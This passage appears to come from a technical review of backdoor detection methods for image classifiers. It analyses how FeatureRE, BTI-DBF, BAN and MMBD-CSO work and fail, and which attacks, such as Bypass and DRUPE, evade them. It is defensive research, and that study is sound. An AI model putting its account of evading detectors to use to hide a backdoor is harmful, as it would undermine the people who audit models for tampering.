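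In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues tested six detectors on 20 ResNet18 networks with SSDT backdoors. FeatureRE, UNICORN, Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none of the backdoors. BAN and the repaired version of BTI-DBF detected all 20, although Xu and colleagues write in the text that methods other than BAN fail.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to SSDT's backdoor features lying close to ordinary features. BTI-DBF's success is evidence against this, because BTI-DBF also has to separate the two. A simpler explanation is that the four unsuccessful methods look for one change that sends images of many classes to the same label. Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE for 400 epochs per class, which suggests that they ran one search per target label instead of one per pair of source and target labels. If so, the test doesn't show how the published algorithm would perform.

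Yang and colleagues varied how selective a trigger was. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors that had a single source class, and measured collateral damage, the share of triggered images from other classes that the network also assigns to the target class. They then ran their own detector, MMBD-CSO, which is described later in this section.

| Collateral damage | ASR on the source class | Backdoors detected |
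|---|---|---|
| 54.27% | 92.16% | 96% |
| 29.34% | 93.61% | 76% |
| 24.55% | 92.11% | 70% |
| 12.46% | 87.14% | 62% |
| 11.77% | 88.85% | 46% |

Detection fell by half while the ASR fell by about three points, so a weaker backdoor can't explain much of the drop. Many "source-specific" triggers evidently also work on images from other classes, which makes them easier to detect. However, each detection rate comes from five runs on each of ten networks, so one network can change it by 10 points.

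### Triggers whose label depends on the image

Under all-to-all targeting, the trigger moves an image of class $y$ to class $y+1$. With a linear head, a single backdoor subspace can't produce this behaviour. Let $b_c$ be the part of class $c$'s logit that comes from the fixed features, which is the same for every triggered image, and let $r_c(x)$ be the part that comes from the free features. For an image $x$ of class $y$ to end up in class $y+1$, the network needs

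$$b_{y+1} - b_y > r_y(x) - r_{y+1}(x).$$

If the free features still favour the correct class, the right-hand side is positive, so $b_{y+1}$ must be larger than $b_y$. For ten classes, this gives

$$b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_9 < b_0,$$

which is impossible. In ResNet18, then, an all-to-all trigger has to change the features differently for different classes, or else weaken the evidence for the correct class as well.

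Giving each pair of classes its own subspace removes the contradiction. FeatureRE can look for these subspaces by searching over pairs of classes, and in the original paper's tests it still classified most all-to-all networks correctly.

All-to-all backdoors also behave differently during training. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tracked BadNets and WaNet backdoors through the first ten epochs. The ASR of the single-target versions quickly approached 100%, much as in Zhang and colleagues' account of networks that learn the backdoor first, but that of the all-to-all versions stayed below clean accuracy.

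Hou and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are not easier to learn than ordinary features. But a network can reliably predict the next class only if it recognises the current one, so the attack success rate would lag behind clean accuracy even if the network had learned to detect the trigger almost immediately.

### BTI-DBF's mask and why it can fail

Some triggers may leave only a weak trace among the features. BTI-DBF tries to avoid looking for that trace directly. It first finds the features that the network needs for clean images, and treats what is left as the backdoor's. Its mask therefore has the opposite meaning to FeatureRE's $m$, so it gets a different letter here, $q$. In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu and colleagues find it by solving

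$$\min_q\; \mathcal{L}\big(B(q\odot a),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(B((1-q)\odot a),\,y\big)$$

over clean images with activations $a$ and correct labels $y$. The selected features should classify the image correctly, and the remainder should get it wrong.

A generator network $G$ then learns to change the remainder as much as possible and the selected features as little as possible:

$$\min_G\; \lVert q\odot(A(x)-A(G(x)))\rVert - \lVert (1-q)\odot(A(x)-A(G(x)))\rVert,$$

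with a limit on how far $G(x)$ may be from $x$. Neither step mentions a target label, so one search covers all classes. The method also doesn't need the backdoor features to take fixed values. A trigger that shifts a feature by a constant amount would count as well as one that sets it to a constant, provided that the mask leaves this feature in the remainder.

The weakness of the first step is that it has a solution that separates nothing. If $q$ is 1 everywhere, the first term is the network's ordinary loss on clean images, say 0.05. The remainder is all zeros, so the head receives no information and gives the ten classes roughly equal probabilities. Its loss is then about $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and the objective is about $0.05 - 2.30 = -2.25$.

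Another mask can beat this score only if the remainder pushes clean images towards wrong labels. Backdoor features often won't do this, because they should be mostly inactive on clean images. If $1-q$ is therefore zero, the second step loses the term that rewards change, and the best $G$ returns the image unaltered.

The BAN paper identified this problem. Xu and colleagues repaired it by adding a penalty on the size of the mask:

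$$\min_q\; \mathcal{L}\big(B(q\odot a),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(B((1-q)\odot a),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert q\rVert_1.$$

The penalty gives the all-ones mask a high loss. This is why the repaired version, as reported earlier, found most of the BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoors that the original had missed.

The original mask can't have collapsed completely in every network, though. In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu and colleagues also trained the generator to change all features, without a mask. This version identified the right target label in only 22% to 68% of trials, depending on the attack, compared with 98% to 100% with the mask. Whether the mask collapses may depend on how the network was trained or how long the search runs.

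### How prominent the backdoor features are

Xu and colleagues used the repaired mask to measure what they call the prominence of backdoor features. They fed only the remainder, $(1-q)\odot a$, to the head and computed the loss for the correct label. A high loss should mean that the isolated backdoor features pull the head strongly away from that label. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 network per attack. Its second column gives the sum of the mask's entries as a share of the maximum, 8,192.

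| Attack | Mask size | Loss from selected features | Loss from the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 90% | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 96% | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 87% | 0.09 | 2.80 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that BadNets and Blend have weak backdoor features. They suggest that FeatureRE and similar methods miss such backdoors because the limits in their searches favour strong features.

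Much of the gap between 0.26 and 2.34 may come from the size of the masks. WaNet's mask selects 90% of the features and IAD's 96%, which leaves the head with very few. Their losses of 2.34 and 2.25 are close to the 2.30 of a uniform guess, so they could reflect the lack of remaining features rather than a strong backdoor in them. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for BadNets, whose mask grew to 98% and whose loss rose to 2.17 without the size penalty.

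Only Bpp has a loss clearly above the level expected from guessing. Its loss of 2.80 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.80}$, or about 6%, for the correct label, so the remainder seems to push images away from their class.

A loss of 0.26 is also hard to interpret. The BadNets remainder contains 72% of the features, which is enough to classify most clean images correctly if the network's ordinary features are redundant. None of the images has a trigger, so the measurement doesn't show how strongly the backdoor features affect the prediction once a trigger activates them.

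The result also depends heavily on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. In an example network, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 7,898 to 597 and lowered the remainder's loss from 2.24 to 0.23. Xu and colleagues use 0.75, which is between these values, so a small difference between two networks could put them on opposite sides of the drop and make one look ten times as prominent as the other.

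More poisoned data makes BadNets features more prominent. The remainder's loss was 0.17 with 1% of the training data poisoned, 0.35 with 5%, 2.06 with 10%, 2.43 with 20% and 4.27 with 50%. The upper values are well above 2.30, so an almost empty remainder can't explain them. The ASR was at least 98.69% throughout, so a backdoor can work almost perfectly whether or not its features are prominent by this measure. However, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 78% over the same range, so the networks differed in more than their backdoors.

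Feature prominence does not explain FeatureRE's misses well. On ResNet18, FeatureRE found all 20 Blend backdoors, which had the least prominent features, but only 12 of 20 Bpp backdoors, which had the most prominent. For each of the three attacks with intermediate prominence, it found 14 or 15 of 20.

### Noise in the weights

BAN itself doesn't rely only on a mask. It first changes the network's weights slightly to see whether this activates a backdoor. A neuron with inputs $h$, weights $w$ and bias $b$ then computes

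$$\phi\big((1+\delta)\,w\cdot h + (1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

The method chooses $\delta$ and $\xi$ for every neuron to maximize the loss on clean images, with a limit of 0.3 on each for CIFAR-10.

Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted sum of 2.0 from a typical clean image and has a bias of $-2.2$. ReLU turns the total of $-0.2$ into zero, so the neuron is inactive. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\xi = -0.3$, the total becomes

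$$1.3\times 2.0 - 0.7\times 2.2 = 1.06,$$

and the neuron becomes active without any trigger. If it has a weight of 3 for the target label, that label's logit rises by about 3.2 for every such image.

Noise in ordinary neurons also causes errors, but Xu and colleagues expect these to spread over many labels, while errors from backdoor neurons should concentrate on the target. They found that results from the noise alone varied widely between runs. BAN therefore also applies the mask to the noisy network's features and classifies clean images using only the remainder. It flags the network if the predictions concentrate on one label.

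This test assumes that a modest change to the weights is enough to activate the backdoor. It doesn't need a reconstructed trigger, and the backdoor features don't have to be constant or few in number. FeatureRE makes a different assumption, so the two methods may fail on different networks.

### Features shared with the target class

In a clean-label attack, the training images that carry the trigger all belong to the target class. The network could therefore learn the trigger as one more feature of that class, mixed with the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that this mixing was why FeatureRE did worse on this attack than on most others.

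Yang and colleagues measured how similar triggered images are to the target class. For each class, they learned a mask that selects its typical features. They then computed the average cosine similarity between two groups of images on those features, counting negative values as zero. These are their results at the last convolutional layer for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Target class with itself |
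|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Blend | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| IAD | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The clean-label trigger made images slightly less similar to the target class, which counts against the idea that the trigger works through that class's ordinary features. The IAD and Bpp triggers more than doubled the similarity. The networks with WaNet, IAD and Bpp backdoors had a somewhat different architecture, PreActResNet-18, but architecture can't be the whole reason for the increase, since the WaNet trigger barely changed the similarity.

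The figures for IAD and Bpp support the earlier concern that the similarity penalty in FeatureRE's released code could push the search away from the real trigger.

### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

Yang and colleagues use the low overlap of most triggers to make existing detectors more sensitive. One of these detectors, MMBD, searches for an image that gives a label the largest possible lead over all the others. It flags a label whose lead is unusually large. But some classes without a backdoor also have strong features and reach large leads.

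A linear classifier with two features illustrates the remedy. Suppose an ordinary class has the weights $(5,0)$, the backdoor's target class has $(3,2)$, and clean images of both classes vary only along the first axis. The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach is the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for the ordinary class and about 3.6 for the target, so the wrong class looks more suspicious. If the input has to be perpendicular to each class's clean images, only the second axis is left, and the highest scores become 0 for the ordinary class and 2 for the target.

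In the paper's general argument, an ordinary class's weights are a combination of its training images, so any input perpendicular to all of those images scores zero. The target class's weights also include a contribution from triggered images. Part of that contribution is perpendicular to the class's clean images, so an input perpendicular to them can still have a nonzero score. The argument doesn't carry over literally to real data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and only 3,072 values per image, so one class's images may leave no perpendicular direction.

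The practical method, Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), therefore uses a penalty instead of a strict requirement. For MMBD, it searches for an image $z$ that minimises

$$-\Big[s_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} s_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

where

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(A(z),\; v_t\odot A(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the logit of label $k$, $D_t$ contains ten clean images of class $t$, and $v_t$ is the mask of that class's typical features. The ReLU sets negative similarities to zero, so the search can move in the opposite direction from the class without penalty. With $\lambda = 400$, an image whose features point in exactly the same direction as the class's would need a logit lead 400 points larger to offset the penalty.

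CSO uses orthogonality in yet another sense, pushing the whole feature vector away from the directions of one class. Those directions can combine thousands of features, so CSO doesn't need the trigger to occupy separate coordinates.

The mask $v_t$ comes from the same kind of objective as BTI-DBF's mask, with no size penalty, so it could also collapse to all ones. That would do less harm here, because the penalty that compares the images would then use all features. The masks seem to contain some information, because replacing the ten class masks with a single shared one reduced detection from 96% to 88% for ordinary BadNets and from 70% to 36% for the more selective version.

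The next table shows MMBD's detection rates on CIFAR-10 with and without CSO. The low poisoning rate was 1% for Bpp and 5% for the other attacks.

| Attack | MMBD, low rate | With CSO, low rate | MMBD, 10% rate | With CSO, 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| IAD | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Clean-label | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| Bpp | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

CSO also raised the share of clean networks that MMBD classified correctly from 86% to 96%, so the gains don't come from flagging more networks. Detection improved a lot for the clean-label attack, which fits its trigger's small overlap with the target class. Bpp has the largest overlap and is still the hardest to detect, perhaps because the penalty also suppresses part of the trigger's own signal. The poisoning rate clearly matters too, since raising it increased plain MMBD's detection rate on Bpp from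 0% to 66%.

Yang and colleagues also used part of a dog's face as the trigger for the target label "dog", so that the trigger would share the target class's features. As they made it more visible, its similarity to real dogs rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 similarity among real dogs. MMBD-CSO still detected 90% of the backdoors at the highest visibility. So, at least for this class, the overlap has to be very large before the penalty hides a trigger.

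### Overlap by design

Some attackers try to make the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images in general, not just those of the target class. Adap-Blend is the usual test case. Xu and colleagues call it Adap-Blend in the text of the BAN paper but Adap-Patch in the tables. Adap-Blend is probably the correct name, because the trigger they describe is an image blended into the picture.

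The attack did little to hide the backdoors from any of the detectors tested. UNICORN, the repaired BTI-DBF and BAN found all 20, Neural Cleanse found 18, FeatureRE 17 and TABOR 15. FeatureRE did better here than on the plain BadNets patch, which is not designed for concealment.

One likely reason is that Adap-Blend targets defences that cluster training samples. Closing the gap between clean and triggered images doesn't by itself make the backdoor features vary, as an earlier example showed.

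Other defenses also worked well against Adap-Blend. Yang and colleagues detected 98% of its backdoors with MMBD-CSO. In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu and colleagues tested removal by retraining the network on correctly labeled images from their generator, which reduced the ASR from 81.46% to 1.85%. Another test used a backdoor designed to defeat their mask by relying on features that also classify clean images correctly. Retraining lowered its ASR from 99.98% to 0.78%.

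Stronger overlap is a more serious problem. The Bypass attack makes clean and triggered features as hard to tell apart as possible, and MMBD detected none of these backdoors without CSO and 40% with it. DRUPE spreads triggered images out among the clean ones, and MMBD detected 4% of its backdoors without CSO and 60% with it. Yang and colleagues didn't run FeatureRE on either attack. DRUPE would be the more informative test, because dispersing triggered features should directly challenge FeatureRE's limit on feature spread.

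### Separation in other layers

FeatureRE looks for the backdoor at one layer, by default the last convolutional layer. Hou and colleagues examined where clean and poisoned training images separate in ResNet18. They plotted the network's activations for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned, at several depths using t-SNE, which places similar points close together in two dimensions.

With an all-to-all BadNets backdoor, the poisoned images formed visible groups around layers 6 and 10, but these faded in deeper layers. With all-to-all WaNet, the poisoned images showed no clear separation at most depths.

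The fading makes sense for an all-to-all rule, because layers near the output only need to represent the predicted class. A triggered cat image that the network will label "dog" can have the same final features as a clean dog image. In that case, no feature at the last layer marks the trigger, even if a feature at an earlier layer marks it perfectly. A mask at the last layer would select only ordinary dog features.

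These plots are only suggestive, because t-SNE can distort distances, Hou and colleagues judged the separation by eye, and a group can be visible without having any constant features. Yang and colleagues found that CSO worked best at the last layer for triggers with a single source class and target. MMBD-CSO detected 96% of BadNets backdoors there and 74% at the 9th layer.

FLARE measures how unusual each training image's activations are in every layer and keeps the most unusual value from each channel. It then drops layers one at a time, starting from the last, until the clean images form a single stable group instead of one group per class. Finally, it splits the data into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned, since images that share a trigger should stay together as the clustering becomes stricter.

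FLARE needs the training set, so someone who has only the trained network can't use it. FeatureRE could run at several depths instead, but each additional search takes time and adds a chance of a false alarm.

Even at the right layer, the backdoor may not align with individual features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the BAN paper that a fixed mask doesn't always separate ordinary features from backdoor features. A mask can keep or discard a feature, but it can't split one that carries both ordinary and backdoor information. If a trigger fixes only the sum of two features, as in an earlier example, a search would have to look for directions instead of coordinates. FeatureRE, BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF all use masks over coordinates, so they share this limitation, although BAN's noise gives it a second source of evidence.

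### Violating an assumption and escaping detection

A detector can still catch a backdoor whose trigger violates the detector's assumption. BAN's mask failed to isolate the backdoor features in a small fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor. The loss was 2.03 with the selected features and 2.34 with the rest, almost the same as the 1.95 and 2.29 in a clean network. Yet the noise in BAN's test still activated the backdoor, sending 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target label, compared with 419 in the clean network.

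A trigger can fit the assumed geometry and still go undetected. A fixed patch, as used in BadNets, should be the easiest case for FeatureRE, and BadNets scored near the top on both of Zhang and colleagues' measures. Yet in the BAN paper's test, FeatureRE missed 6 of 20 BadNets backdoors on ResNet18. Even if a suitable subspace existed, the search may have stopped too early or used the wrong limits for those networks.

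A detection rate therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor has the assumed geometry. Researchers who plant the trigger themselves could check by measuring how much the selected features vary across triggered images and how often stamping the features' average onto clean images produces the target label. They could then compare the networks that FeatureRE flagged with those it missed. If the features in a missed network varied little and their average usually produced the target label, the search would have failed to find a backdoor that fit the assumption. Otherwise, the backdoor would not have fit it.
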